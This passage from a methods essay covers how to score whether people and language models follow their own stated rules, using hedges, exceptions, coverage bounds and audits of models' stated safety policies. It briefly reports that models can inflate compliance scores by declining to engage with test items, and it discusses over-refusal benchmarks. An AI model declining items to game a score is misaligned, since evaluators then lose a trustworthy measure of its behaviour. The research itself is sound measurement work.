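The last row also gives a perfect score, this time with full coverage, but only if "most" means about a third, which is far below its ordinary meaning. Neither the question nor the setting suggests that reading. The only reason to choose that cut-off is that the participant's answers change there. The participant may have meant "more than half" and overestimated how red the drawings were, but that would be a mistake in applying the rule, not a different rule.

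When a researcher compares speakers, the literal reading also has the drawback of favoring those who leave part of their rule unsaid. Suppose a language model gives the same thirteen answers and says, "I call it red only when more than half of it is red, and otherwise I call it white." It scores 77 percent on either reading. The person who said only "When most of it is red" scores 100 percent on the literal reading, despite behaving identically and probably meaning the same thing. The charitable reading seems fairer for such comparisons, provided that the coder can justify each addition.

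### Text and purpose

Legal scholars have long discussed similar choices using rules such as "no vehicles in the park". Experimenters, including Almeida, Struchiner and Hannikainen, have tested how ordinary people apply such rules when text and purpose conflict. For example, a restaurant might ban dogs to stop noisy animals from disturbing customers. A well-trained guide dog breaks the text of this rule but not its purpose, while a badly behaved pet monkey does the opposite. An unruly dog and a customer with no animal are easy cases because text and purpose agree.

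Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, gave 115 people and four language models all four types of case for each of four rules, including the ones about dogs and vehicles. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the person had broken the rule. Both text and purpose affected the verdicts of the people and of every model. To check that the models were not repeating published results, the researchers also wrote new cases that appeared only after the models' training data ended. Both people and models relied slightly less on the text in the new cases than in the old ones.

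A coder with no instructions is therefore likely to mix the two readings. In an earlier experiment that Nunes and colleagues used for comparison, people who had to answer within four seconds gave more weight to purpose, and those who had to wait 15 seconds gave more weight to text. So hurried coders may read rules differently from careful ones.

Models also differ from one another. When told to reflect before answering, Anthropic's Claude 3 judged that people had broken a rule in 98 percent of cases that violated only its text and 24 percent of those that violated only its purpose. The figures for Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 were 70 and 49 percent. If a researcher uses one of these models as a coder without specifying a reading, the choice of model partly determines which reading is applied. Repeating the coding with the same model may not reveal this, because the models' verdicts varied less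 from run to run than people's did from person to person.

These participants were judging whether someone had broken a rule imposed by somebody else. A stated rule instead describes the speaker's own decisions, and it may have no obvious purpose, as with "when most of it is red". The loan officer's rule does have one, presumably to lend to people who will repay. A retired teacher with a generous pension has no job, so declining the loan fits the rule's wording, but approving it fits the purpose. A coder who follows the purpose here can be less confident than one who reads "when" as "only when", because the officer may really care about jobs.

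*From Literal to Liberal* (2025) offers a prompt that makes a model consider a rule's purpose. The model writes down the user's underlying goal and the explicit rule, then decides whether the rule is a hard constraint or a soft guideline, such as a budget that a purchase could slightly exceed. A codebook could borrow these steps. The prompt then has the model weigh the consequences of following and breaking the rule, because it is meant to help models act well. A coder doesn't need this last step, since coding a violation depends on what the speaker's rule predicts, not on whether breaking it would have been wise.

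### How far reasonable readers diverge

The argument for reading rules literally depends on people largely agreeing on what words mean. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested how far language models agree about rules. They adapted 56 rules from the principles Anthropic published for its Claude models and asked five other models whether responses in real conversations complied with each. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one disagreed in more than 85 percent of them.

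The researchers also told the models to read the rules either narrowly, by their text, or broadly, by their purpose. When the two instructions led to opposite verdicts, the models' verdicts without either instruction usually matched the broad reading. The tendency varied by rule, and most models read a rule about being ethical and avoiding toxicity more narrowly.

To measure disagreement, He and colleagues used entropy. If a share *p* of the judges say that a response complies and the rest say that it does not, the entropy is:

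D = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when all the judges agree, about 0.72 when one of five dissents, and 1 when the judges split evenly. For the five rules that caused the most disagreement, average entropy was at or near its highest when the models had no instruction about how to read the rule. Most instructions reduced it, although for some rules only a few did. This supports specifying a reading in the codebook, whichever one the researcher prefers.

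Rewording the rules also helped. Replacing "respect" with "not infringe upon" in rules about "everyone's privacy" and similar rights reduced entropy from 0.345 to 0.096 across twelve ways of reading the rule. A rule's writer can make such changes, but a coder who made them would be scoring the speaker against a different rule. Principles this abstract probably also produce more disagreement than a rule about red drawings, so the figures are more a warning about vague ideals than an estimate of disagreement over stated rules in general.

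### Reporting both readings

A researcher who cannot settle on one reading of a rule can code it both ways and report two scores. Sugiyama, Oyama and Kataoka (2026) did something similar in *Image-Space Rule Discovery*, a study of AI image editors that had to solve worksheet problems by drawing the answers. Their codebook defined a strict and a loose verdict for each output and how to handle ambiguous cases. Three people judged the same 440 outputs, and they all agreed on 95.5 percent of the strict verdicts and 88.9 percent of the loose ones. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.894 for strict verdicts and 0.783 for loose ones.

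In a separate check of 2,200 outputs from one editor, a single person passed 7.3 percent on the strict standard and 31.0 percent on the loose one. Sugiyama and colleagues were grading drawings against fixed tasks, so their two standards are not quite literal and charitable readings of someone's words. Still, their results fit the claim, made for literal readings, that strictness makes coding more repeatable. They also show how much a published score can depend on the standard used.

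For the thirteen drawings, the literal reading would give a score of 100 percent with 46 percent coverage, and the charitable reading would give 77 percent with full coverage. Reporting "a range of 77 to 100 percent" without the coverage would be misleading, because the two scores describe different sets of items. Other readings can also fall outside this range, as a third one did at 69 percent. The codebook should fix both readings in advance, because if coders could add any reading they liked, the range would soon become too wide to be useful.

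Under those conditions, reporting both readings is worth the extra work because it shows whether the ranking of two speakers depends on how their rules are interpreted. The person and the model who gave identical answers about the drawings would differ by 23 points on the literal reading and not at all on the charitable one, which suggests that the difference comes from the wording.

### Equal charity for people and models

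Two scores per speaker do not help if coders are more charitable to some speakers than to others. Nemitz and colleagues asked people and five models how much of an object must be a certain colour for it to count as that colour. People who answered before seeing the drawings gave an average threshold of 60 percent, but in practice began using the colour name at about 33 percent. The researchers attributed this to a known tendency to overestimate how much of a picture a colour covers, and concluded that people were trying to follow their rules. They counted the models' mismatches as genuine violations, although three of the five models also overestimated coverage.

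Nemitz and colleagues had other reasons to treat the models differently from people. Two models estimated coverage accurately and still broke their rules. All five were also less faithful for familiar objects in their usual colours than for abstract shapes. People showed no such difference, and a general tendency to overestimate would not explain the models' gap. Even so, an excuse that applies to people should apply to any model that shows the same misperception.

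The opposite bias is just as possible. A coder who remembers Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers may dismiss a person's short reply as a rationalisation, but interpret every gap in a model's fluent paragraph charitably.

A coder can read a model's stated rule as charitably as a person's without settling whether language models mean anything. Instead of asking what the speaker meant, the coder can ask what a sensible listener would take the words to commit the speaker to. People will rely on the same conventions when they read a model's rule as when they read a person's, and the results of Nunes and colleagues suggest that models are sensitive to more than the letter of a rule.

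Equal treatment doesn't always require a generous reading. Mittal's study of safety policies instructed the classifying model to treat "always refuse" and "no exceptions" as signs of an absolute rule, and to label policies "opaque" if they were too vague to classify. People often say "always" when they mean "nearly always", but Mittal's questionnaire asked about exceptions separately, so a model that answered "none" had ruled out the looser meaning. The same coding would be fair to a person who had filled in the same form.

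A researcher can test whether coders are equally charitable to people and models by labeling some of the people's rules as a model's and some of the models' rules as a person's. If the predictions change with the label, the coders are responding to who they think is speaking.

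## Exceptions, hedges and probabilistic rules

Suppose a shop clerk handles 20 refund requests from customers who have no receipt, refuses 12 and pays 8. Asked for a rule, the clerk might give any of these replies:

- "I refuse, unless it was a gift."
- "I refuse, unless there's a good reason."
- "I usually refuse."

The first reply lists its exception, so a coder can check each request for it. The second reply's exception is open-ended, so the coder has to work out what it covers. "Usually" is a claim about how often the clerk refuses, so a coder can't confirm or contradict it from a single request.

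### Listed exceptions

The coder checks the exception before the main rule, as with the loan officer's "unless". Suppose five of the 20 items were gifts, and the clerk refunded all five and three others. Read literally, the clerk's exception only exempts gifts from the policy of refusing refunds. The five gifts are then undetermined, so the clerk has 3 violations in 15 scored items, a faithfulness rate of 80 percent. A charitable coder might take the clerk to mean that gifts get a refund, which gives 3 violations in 20 and a rate of 85 percent. The codebook should specify whether an exception suspends the rule or reverses it.

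Speakers may also leave out exceptions they know about. *Rule-Plus-Exception Model of Classification Learning* (Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley, 1994) proposes that people learn to sort objects by forming simple logical rules and remembering occasional exceptions. Learning in the model, RULEX, is partly random, so two people who see the same examples can end up with different rules and exceptions. If people learn this way, the clerk might have a general policy of refusing but remember that the shop always takes back one faulty brand of kettle.

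If the clerk doesn't mention the kettles, paying for one violates the *stated* rule, even though the clerk did what they meant to do. A researcher who wants such exceptions has to ask for them, as in Mittal's questionnaire. Repeating an item can also help, because a clerk who pays for the kettle every time is more likely to be remembering an exception than having a lapse of attention. The coder still shouldn't add that exception to the coded rule, because it was inferred from the responses rather than stated.

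People's average responses are a poor guide to whether they work this way. *Generalizations by Rule Models and Exemplar Models of Category Learning* compared RULEX with ALCOVE, a model that classifies new objects by their similarity to remembered examples. Both models predicted average responses extremely well, but each had trouble with some of the patterns in individuals' responses.

### Open-ended exceptions

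Philosophers of science have long argued about laws that hold only "other things being equal", or *ceteris paribus*. Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002), in *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, argue that adding this phrase to a claim makes it untestable. Suppose someone claims that, other things being equal, all Fs are Gs. Knowing that something is an F doesn't tell us it will be a G, because other things may not be equal. It doesn't even give us a probability, because we can't estimate how often they are unequal. To predict a G, we have to assume that other things are equal in this case. If we can check that assumption, we can write it into the law and drop the phrase, but if we can't, our prediction depends on something untestable.

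Having a good explanation for every counterexample to a rule doesn't show that the rule holds. Many white substances are safe to eat, and chemistry can presumably explain why each of the others is dangerous. As Earman and colleagues point out, this is no evidence for a law that white substances are safe, other things being equal. Similarly, even if a clerk can justify all eight refunds, that doesn't show that they follow a rule of refusing refunds.

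In *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, Earman and Roberts (1999) raised the worry that scientists could quietly change what counts as interference to fit new data. Lange (2002) replies in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* that scientists could do the same with an explicit law by reinterpreting its terms. For Lange, an open-ended clause has a definite meaning if people share enough background to argue about what falls under it without first checking whether the law held. Suppose Jones claims to be able to run a four-minute mile except on a muddy track, with an injured leg "or something like that". Jones then fails on a dry track in good health, and blames the race being on the third Sunday in March. The date is nothing like mud or an injury, so Jones's clause no longer means anything definite.

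A different reply, from Glymour's *A Semantics and Methodology for Ceteris Paribus Hypotheses*, is that at least some of these claims can be verified or refuted "in the limit". Roughly, someone who kept collecting evidence indefinitely would eventually settle on the right verdict. This is little help when the only evidence is 20 refund requests.

Lange's condition is more useful because a coder can apply it directly. The researcher gives the 20 requests, without the clerk's decisions, to people who judge whether each contains a good reason for a refund. Suppose they find a good reason in seven requests, and the clerk paid six of those seven and two of the other 13. If the exception suspends the rule, the seven are undetermined and the clerk broke the rule in two of the remaining 13, a faithfulness rate of 85 percent. A coder who already knew the decisions could probably find a good reason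 in all eight requests that the clerk paid, and report 100 percent.

The judges need some idea of what the clerk means by "good". Earman and colleagues allow that "other things being equal" can point to more precise information. If an oncologist says that smoking causes cancer, other things being equal, we can ask why she doesn't think it prevents cancer, and she can cite cancer rates and laboratory tests. A researcher can likewise ask the clerk for examples of good reasons and give them to the judges. If the clerk has none and the judges cannot agree, the exception could cover anything, and the rule becomes almost impossible to violate.

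### What numbers people attach to frequency words

A coder can test a rule containing "usually" only after giving the word a number. Bocklisch, Bocklisch and Krems (2011), in *Sometimes, often, and always*, asked German students to translate 11 frequency expressions into a typical number of cases out of 100. The table gives the average answers of 85 students for six of these expressions, and the standard deviation shows how widely the answers varied.

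| Expression (translated) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes | 33 | 11 |
| Frequently | 66 | 15 |
| Often | 70 | 13 |
| Most of the time | 75 | 9 |
| Almost always | 88 | 9 |
| Always | 97 | 6 |

"Usually" was not on their list, but Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) put it at 77 percent in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, which combines earlier studies into a table of 115 expressions.

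Averages like these are fairly stable. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) compared 20 studies covering 52 expressions and found that the averages varied only modestly for most of them. The main exception was "possible", which meant distinctly different things to different people. The paper also found that adding "very" roughly halves an expression's distance from the end of the scale, so if "likely" means 70 percent, "very likely" should mean about 85.

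Individuals' readings of probability phrases vary much more than the averages do. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, showed people pairs of spinners with different probabilities and asked which one a phrase described better, and by how much. From the answers they worked out a *membership function* μ(p) for each person and phrase, which is 0 if the phrase doesn't apply to probability p at all, 1 if it applies perfectly, and in between if it applies partly. They also asked for the lowest and highest probability that each phrase could describe. The typical person's range was about 10 percentage points wide for "almost certain" and more than 50 for "possible".

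Budescu and Wallsten (1995), in *Processing Linguistic Probabilities*, review many such studies and conclude that interpretations vary far more between people than within one person over time. They also describe an experiment with weather forecasters, whose official guidelines allowed "chance" only for probabilities of 30 to 50 percent. The forecasters didn't keep to this range outside their own field. On average, they took "chance" to mean 39 percent when it referred to a twisted ankle being sprained rather than broken, but 18 percent when it referred to life-threatening effects from a flu shot. Even if a codebook standardises how coders read a word, speakers will evidently still use it in different ways.

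Their review covers probability words, but the meaning of frequency words also depends on context. *When "sometimes" means "often"* (2024) found that readers infer a higher frequency from the same adverb when the behaviour fits a stereotype. A coder who thinks language models are overcautious might therefore assign a higher number to "I often refuse" when a model wrote it than when a clerk did.

The safest course is to give each hedging word a range in the codebook, perhaps 70 to 90 percent for "usually", and to ask speakers afterwards what number they meant, as with the loan officer's debt limit.

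### How language models use these words

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 language models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 probability expressions. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and gave similar numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave somewhat higher numbers than people for the rest, and the largest gap was for "possible", at about 51 for the models and 37 for people. Asking for an explanation made individual models more consistent but increased the differences between models.

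Agreement was weaker in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024), where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people on some expressions but not others. But a model can interpret a word as people do and still use it differently. Petridis and colleagues tested this by asking each model for a phrase to describe a number and then, in a separate query, for the number that the phrase represents. Most models returned roughly the original number, but a few did no better than chance.

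Duan and colleagues instead had GPT-4o answer science questions using expressions of uncertainty, then calculated the probability for each expression that best predicted whether the answers were correct. "Almost certain" came out at 68 percent, compared with 92 percent for people, and "very likely" at 36 percent, compared with 85. They interpret this as a difference in meaning between the model's expressions and people's. It could equally be overconfidence, since a person who was often wrong when "almost certain" would also get a low number.

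These numbers come from the speaker's behaviour, so a coder shouldn't use them to interpret a stated rule. The codebook's range for "usually" should apply to both people and models. Petridis and colleagues tested 11 expressions, none of which was a frequency word, so their results are only indirect evidence about how models understand "usually".

### Scoring "I usually refuse"

If a coder treats "I usually refuse" as a prediction that the clerk will refuse every request, the clerk's eight refunds in 20 requests count as violations and the faithfulness rate is 60 percent. This method penalises speakers who describe themselves accurately. A clerk who says "I refuse 70 percent of the time" and does exactly that would score only 14 out of 20.

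The claim is about the whole set of requests, so the coder should mark each request as undetermined and make one prediction about the total. Suppose "usually" means that the clerk refuses each request with probability p. The probability of k or fewer refusals in n requests comes from the binomial distribution:

P(k or fewer) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n requests the clerk refuses. The table applies the formula to 12 refusals in 20.

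| "Usually" means | Expected refusals | Probability of 12 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 14 | 0.23 |
| 77 percent | 15.4 | 0.07 |
| 80 percent | 16 | 0.03 |
| 90 percent | 18 | 0.0004 |

If "usually" means 70 percent, a clerk who is telling the truth would refuse 12 or fewer of 20 requests nearly a quarter of the time. If it means 90 percent, this would happen about once in 2,400 sets of 20. Many researchers reject a claim when this probability is below 0.05. By that standard, a coder would reject the claim at 90 percent but not at 70 percent, and would narrowly avoid rejecting it at 77 percent, the figure in Duan and colleagues' table. If the codebook gives a range of 70 to 90 percent, the coder should reject the claim only if every value in the range leads to rejection. The coder should therefore not reject this claim, since 70 percent is consistent with the refusals.

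The number of requests matters as much as the share refused. Three refusals in five requests is 60 percent, but even if "usually" means 90 percent, the probability of three or fewer is 0.08, so five requests are too few to reject either the 90 percent or the 70 percent reading. With 60 refusals in 100 requests, the claim fails even if "usually" means 70 percent, because the probability of 60 or fewer is then about 0.02.

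Passing the test isn't strong support for the claim. A clerk who tossed a coin for each request would refuse 12 or more out of 20 about a quarter of the time. The calculation also assumes that the requests are independent, so 20 near-identical requests provide less evidence than 20 varied ones. The requests should also be typical of those the clerk had in mind. If the researcher chose sympathetic customers, a clerk who refuses 90 percent of ordinary requests could still refuse only 12 of the 20.

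A clerk who refuses 70 percent of the time would be very unlikely to refuse all 20, but it seems odd to call that a violation. Alstott, in *Scalar implicature in adverbial vs. nominal quantifiers*, showed people two-week calendars of the shirts a character had worn and asked how natural various sentences sounded as descriptions. When the character had worn a blue shirt on all 14 days, people rated "usually wore a blue shirt" about 22 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than "wore a blue shirt on most days". "Usually" therefore suggests "not always" less strongly than "most" suggests "not all", which is a reason to test only for too few refusals.

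### Rules that give each item a probability

Some rules give different probabilities for different items. The clerk might say, "I refuse nine times out of ten for electronics, but only about three in ten for clothes." A researcher can score such a rule as if it were a weather forecast. Let q be the probability of refusal that the rule gives for a request, and let y be 1 if the clerk refuses and 0 otherwise. The two most common measures are:

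Brier score = average of (q − y)²

logarithmic score = average of −ln(probability that the rule gave to what actually happened)

The Brier score takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. Lower is better for both.

Both are *proper* scoring rules, which means that, on average, speakers get their best score by stating the true probability. If the clerk really refuses with probability p and states q, the expected Brier score is:

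(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is zero only when q equals p, and the second doesn't depend on what the clerk says. Averaging the distance between q and y would not be proper, because it would reward exaggeration. A clerk who refuses 70 percent of the time would expect a score of 0.42 for saying so and a better score, 0.30, for claiming to always refuse.

Suppose ten of the 20 requests were for electronics and ten were for clothes, and the clerk refused nine of the electronics requests and three of the clothes requests. The table shows how several rules score against these decisions.

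| Stated rule | q | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I refuse half the time" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| "I usually refuse", read as 70 percent | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| "I usually refuse", read as 90 percent | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| "I always refuse" | 1 | 0.40 | Infinite |
| "Nine in ten for electronics, three in ten for clothes" | 0.9 or 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

For the second row, the Brier score is (12 × 0.3² + 8 × 0.7²) ÷ 20 = 0.25. The rule that separates electronics from clothes scores best because it also identifies *which* requests the clerk tends to refuse.

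The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more severely than the Brier score does. A single refund makes the score for "always" infinite, because the rule assigns a refund zero probability. If the coder uses the 98 percent that Mosteller and Youtz report for "always", the score is 1.58, still the worst in the table. The Brier score is easier to use with everyday language, since people seldom mean exactly 100 percent when they say "always".

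Neither score directly measures faithfulness. The clothes-and-electronics rule matches the clerk's refusal rates exactly but still scores 0.15 because of the p(1 − p) term, which reflects variation in the clerk's decisions that the rule doesn't try to predict. A truthful claim to refuse half the time will score 0.25, while a truthful claim to always refuse will score 0. To compare speakers, researchers should use the (q − p)² term, with the observed share of refusals as an estimate of p. For the clerk's overall refusal rate of 60 percent, that term is 0.01 if "usually" means 70 percent and 0.09 if it means 90 percent.

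### Hedges about behaviour and about self-knowledge

"I usually refuse" and "I think I always refuse" both sound cautious, but the first means that the clerk sometimes pays, while the second is an uncertain claim that the clerk never does. If the clerk refuses 12 times in 20, "I always refuse" is false, and adding "I think" doesn't turn it into a claim about refusing most of the time.

The coder should therefore remove a hedge about self-knowledge before coding the rule and record it separately as a degree of confidence. In Duan and colleagues' table of human ratings, "I think" corresponds to 63 percent. If the clerk was 63 percent confident in a rule that turned out to be false, the Brier score is 0.63², or about 0.40. One such mistake proves little, because someone who is 63 percent confident should be wrong about 37 percent of the time. A researcher would need to collect many rules with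 the same hedge and check whether about 63 percent of them were true.

Some phrases are hard to classify. "I lean towards refusing" most naturally describes a weak tendency, which a coder might read as refusing more than half the time. Twelve refusals in 20 would fit that reading, and only five or fewer would clearly contradict it. "I'd probably refuse", said about a particular request, could mean that the clerk's decisions vary or that the clerk is unsure what they would do.

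With a language model, a researcher can often tell these apart by presenting the same request in many fresh conversations. If the model refuses seven times in ten, its behaviour varies. If it refuses every time, "probably" expressed uncertainty about a fixed behaviour. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses repeated answers to choose hedges. It estimates a model's confidence in an assertion by comparing it with the model's other answers, then chooses a hedge that people associate with that level of confidence. A model trained this way would use "probably" to describe how much its answers vary, so a coder could reasonably treat the word as a claim about behaviour.

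Agents can also hedge during a decision, as when a poker-playing agent uses hedging words to override its own rule. These hedges are not part of the stated rule, so the coder shouldn't use them to soften it.

People will probably remember a request they see ten times, so the researcher has to ask them what a hedge meant rather than infer it from repeated answers. A simple follow-up is "Do you sometimes do otherwise, or are you just not sure?" Models should get the same question so that the comparison is fair.

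## How underspecified rules raise measured faithfulness

Vague words, open-ended exceptions and hedges leave items undetermined, and the faithfulness rate excludes those items. This tends to give vague speakers higher scores than precise speakers who behave the same way, even though the exclusion seems neutral because the speaker made no commitment about those items.

### Four ways to treat undetermined items

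Let *c* be the coverage of a coded rule and *v* the violation rate on the items that have a prediction. Of *n* items, *cn* have a prediction. The responses match the prediction on *c*(1 − *v*)*n* items and violate it on *cvn*, which leaves (1 − *c*)*n* undetermined. A researcher can exclude the undetermined items, count them all as compliant, count them all as failures, or give each half a point.

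The reply "When a good amount of it is red" shows how far apart the results can be. In the example of the thirteen drawings, the participant answered "white" up to 20 percent and "red" from 30 percent. A coder who hasn't seen these answers might decide that 10 percent is clearly not a good amount, that 70 percent clearly is, and that the wording doesn't determine an answer from 20 to 60 percent. The coded rule then predicts "white" at 0, 5 and 10 percent and "red" at 70, 80, 90 and 100, and leaves the other six drawings undetermined. The participant's answers match all seven predictions, so *c* is 7/13 and *v* is 0.

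| Undetermined items | Faithfulness rate | "A good amount" | "Most" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 1 − v | 100% | 77% |
| Counted as compliant | 1 − cv | 100% | 77% |
| Counted as failures | c(1 − v) | 54% | 77% |
| Given half credit | c(1 − v) + (1 − c)/2 | 77% | 77% |

The last column shows the reply "When most of it is red" on its charitable reading. Its score never changes because it leaves nothing undetermined. The two replies get the same score under half credit only because the participant happened to violate "most" on exactly half of the six drawings that "a good amount" leaves open.

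Counting undetermined items as compliant makes some sense, since nobody can break a commitment they didn't make. But it rewards vagueness most directly, because a rule that predicted nothing would score 100 percent. Counting them as failures penalises people who truly have no fixed boundary, and it combines how clearly someone speaks and how consistently they act in one number. Half credit is the expected score for guessing at random between two responses, so it suits a two-response task like this one better than a task with ten.

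The second and third rows are most useful together, as bounds on the score if the speaker had said enough to determine every item without changing any existing predictions. The score would be 1 − cv if all the newly determined responses matched and c(1 − v) if none did. Half credit gives the midpoint. The bounds are 1 − c apart, so for a rule that covers half of the items, they span half of the scale.

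It is reasonable to assume that "a good amount" has a single cut-off, since adding red to a drawing can't make it less red, and this assumption narrows the bounds. The participant switched from "white" to "red" between 20 and 30 percent, and no single cut-off can contradict all six undetermined answers. The cut-off that contradicts the most answers lies between 60 and 70 percent. It contradicts five, which gives a score of 8/13, or 62 percent. The bounds are then 62 to 100 percent instead of 54 to 100.

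Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, calculated something close to a lower bound on scores for a different kind of missing item, tests that a model declined to engage with. They tested language models against published rules, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's specifications for their own models, and excluded these cases. They point out that a model can raise its score by declining, without meeting any obligation. On OpenAI's specification, three models declined between 3.3 and 4.6 percent of the tests. Counting all of those as violations lowered their scores by 1.3 to 2.9 points. This narrowed the 12.8-point gap between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4o by 1.6 points and left the models' order unchanged.

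The bound is tight because few answers were missing, but it doesn't account for rules that were left out. Rhodes and Singer extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven documents and kept the 489 that at least two of three models classified as something an AI assistant could obey or break in a single response. Many of the rest bind companies and don't belong in such a test, but others were probably usable. An expert who reviewed 18 rejected rules from the two AI companies' specifications would have kept ten of them.

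### Why vague rules avoid the hardest items

If undetermined items count as compliant, the score is 1 − *cv*, where *c* is the share of items the rule covers and *v* is the violation rate on those items, so lower coverage raises the score even when *v* stays the same. If undetermined items are excluded, lower coverage raises the score only when people violate precise rules more often on the items a vague rule leaves out than on the items it covers.

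To see this, compare a vague rule with a more precise one that makes the same predictions wherever the vague rule makes any, and also covers everything else. Let *u* be the violation rate on the extra items. The precise rule scores 1 − cv − (1 − c)u and the vague one scores 1 − v, so the vague rule's advantage is:

(1 − c)(u − v)

"Most" and "a good amount" are related in this way. The participant violated "most" at 30, 40 and 50 percent, which are three of the six drawings that "a good amount" leaves open. So *u* is 1/2, *v* is 0, and the advantage is 6/13 × 1/2, or 23 percentage points.

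There is good reason to expect *u* to exceed *v* in general, because words tend to be vague about the same cases that people find hard to judge. Participants in the study by Nemitz and colleagues gave their rule as an exact percentage, which left no case undetermined. Their faithfulness was lowest for drawings that were 20 to 55 percent coloured, where they were also least confident, and it fell to about 30 percent for drawings that were half coloured. Above 55 percent, almost everyone used the colour's name. If participants had said "a good amount" instead of choosing a number, most of their violations would not have been scored.

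Ordinary categories show a similar pattern. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students in two separate sessions whether items belonged to categories such as furniture. The students consistently said that chairs are furniture and cucumbers are not, but they often contradicted themselves about intermediate cases such as bookends. According to the textbook chapter *5.2 Nature of Categories*, people changed their minds about borderline items up to 22 percent of the time. When someone gives two different answers about bookends, at least one violates any rule that gives bookends a fixed answer. A change rate of 22 percent therefore implies a violation rate of at least 11 percent on those items, whatever precise rule the person states. If the rule is vague about bookends, neither answer counts as a violation.

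Machine-learning researchers use the same relationship deliberately. A *selective classifier* predicts only when it is confident, which usually makes its predictions more accurate. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses a *risk-coverage curve* to plot the error rate on attempted items against the share of items attempted. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) uses the equivalent trade-off between accuracy and coverage. An engineer who reported 99 percent accuracy without saying that the system had skipped half of its inputs would mislead readers. A faithfulness rate reported without coverage is misleading in the same way, although the speaker may not have meant to skip anything. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) introduced a similar concept for models' explanations, labeling an input "unsimulatable" when a person cannot infer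 the model's answer from its explanation.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect of exclusions can be. The researchers asked 24 language models which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should take priority, and used the answers to rank 16 values for each model. They then ranked the same values by the model's choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. When the models had to pick a side every time, the correlation for Meta's Llama-3.1-405B was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the researchers let the models answer "equal" or "it depends" to the abstract questions and dropped those answers. The dilemmas still forced a choice, so only the treatment of the stated values had changed.

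Mahajan and colleagues argue that the exclusions filter out weak preferences. The figure of 0.7 therefore fairly describes how well the model's firm preferences match its choices, but not how well its stated values match them overall. Exclusion can also lower the correlation. When the researchers also allowed neutral answers to the dilemmas and dropped them, it fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few choices remained for a reliable ranking. They recommend modelling indecision explicitly instead of discarding it.

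### An audit of self-stated safety policies

Mittal asked four models to describe their policies on 45 categories of harmful request, and made exclusions at two levels. A judge model, DeepSeek-V3.1, first sorted each stated policy into one of four types. Mittal describes the judge as external to the models under test, but it was one of them.

- An *absolute* rule refuses every request in the category.
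- A *conditional* rule refuses by default but names conditions for complying, such as permission from a copyright holder.
- An *adaptive* rule names conditions and also depends on how the user frames the request, for instance as fiction.
- An *opaque* policy is too vague to test.

Each model then responded to 450 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, ten per category. It also responded to 9,000 altered versions of them, including misspellings, slang and translations, and to 2,424 mostly harmless requests from two other collections, XSTest and OR-Bench. All three testable types of rule predict refusal of the harmful requests, because those requests don't meet the stated conditions. Mittal marked some individual requests "unpredictable" and excluded them from the score, along with all opaque policies. A model's overall score is the average of its category scores.

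| Model | Absolute | Conditional | Adaptive | Opaque | Score | Score after opacity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 | 9 | 3 | 13 | 0.800 | 0.568 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 | 32 | 0 | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0.294 | 0.294 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.245 |

OpenAI's o4-mini has the highest score, but that score excludes the 29 percent of its policies that were opaque. To check whether excluding them explained its lead, Mittal multiplied each model's score by the share of its policies that were not opaque. This gives the lower bound c(1 − v), applied to categories instead of items, and leaves o4-mini only slightly ahead of GPT-4.1. The corresponding upper bound for o4-mini is about 0.86.

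Mittal also compared the models on the 32 categories where all four had stated a testable rule. The order stayed the same, with o4-mini at 0.800, GPT-4.1 at 0.566, DeepSeek at 0.299 and Llama at 0.249. This is a better check than the penalty because it compares the models on the same categories and makes no assumption about the missing policies.

o4-mini's lead looks less secure if the labels are uncertain. A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with DeepSeek on 156 of the 180 policies, but 18 of the 24 disagreements concerned o4-mini. GPT-4o labelled as opaque 13 of the o4-mini rules that DeepSeek had labelled absolute. If the 13 that DeepSeek had already labelled opaque stayed that way, 26 of o4-mini's 45 policies would be untestable. Assuming its average on the rest remained 0.800, its bounds would widen to 0.34 and 0.92. GPT-4.1's 0.545 lies well inside that range.

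"Opaque" also covers refusals to state a policy. Mittal's example is o4-mini's reply when asked for its policy on hate speech: "I'm sorry, but I can't share that." A vague rule can still be applied to clear cases, as "a good amount" can to a drawing that is 90 percent red. A refusal states no rule, so there is nothing to code. Combining the two makes it hard to tell whether o4-mini describes its rules poorly or declines to discuss certain subjects. Coders should give refusals their own label and report how many there were.

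### Which requests the audit scored

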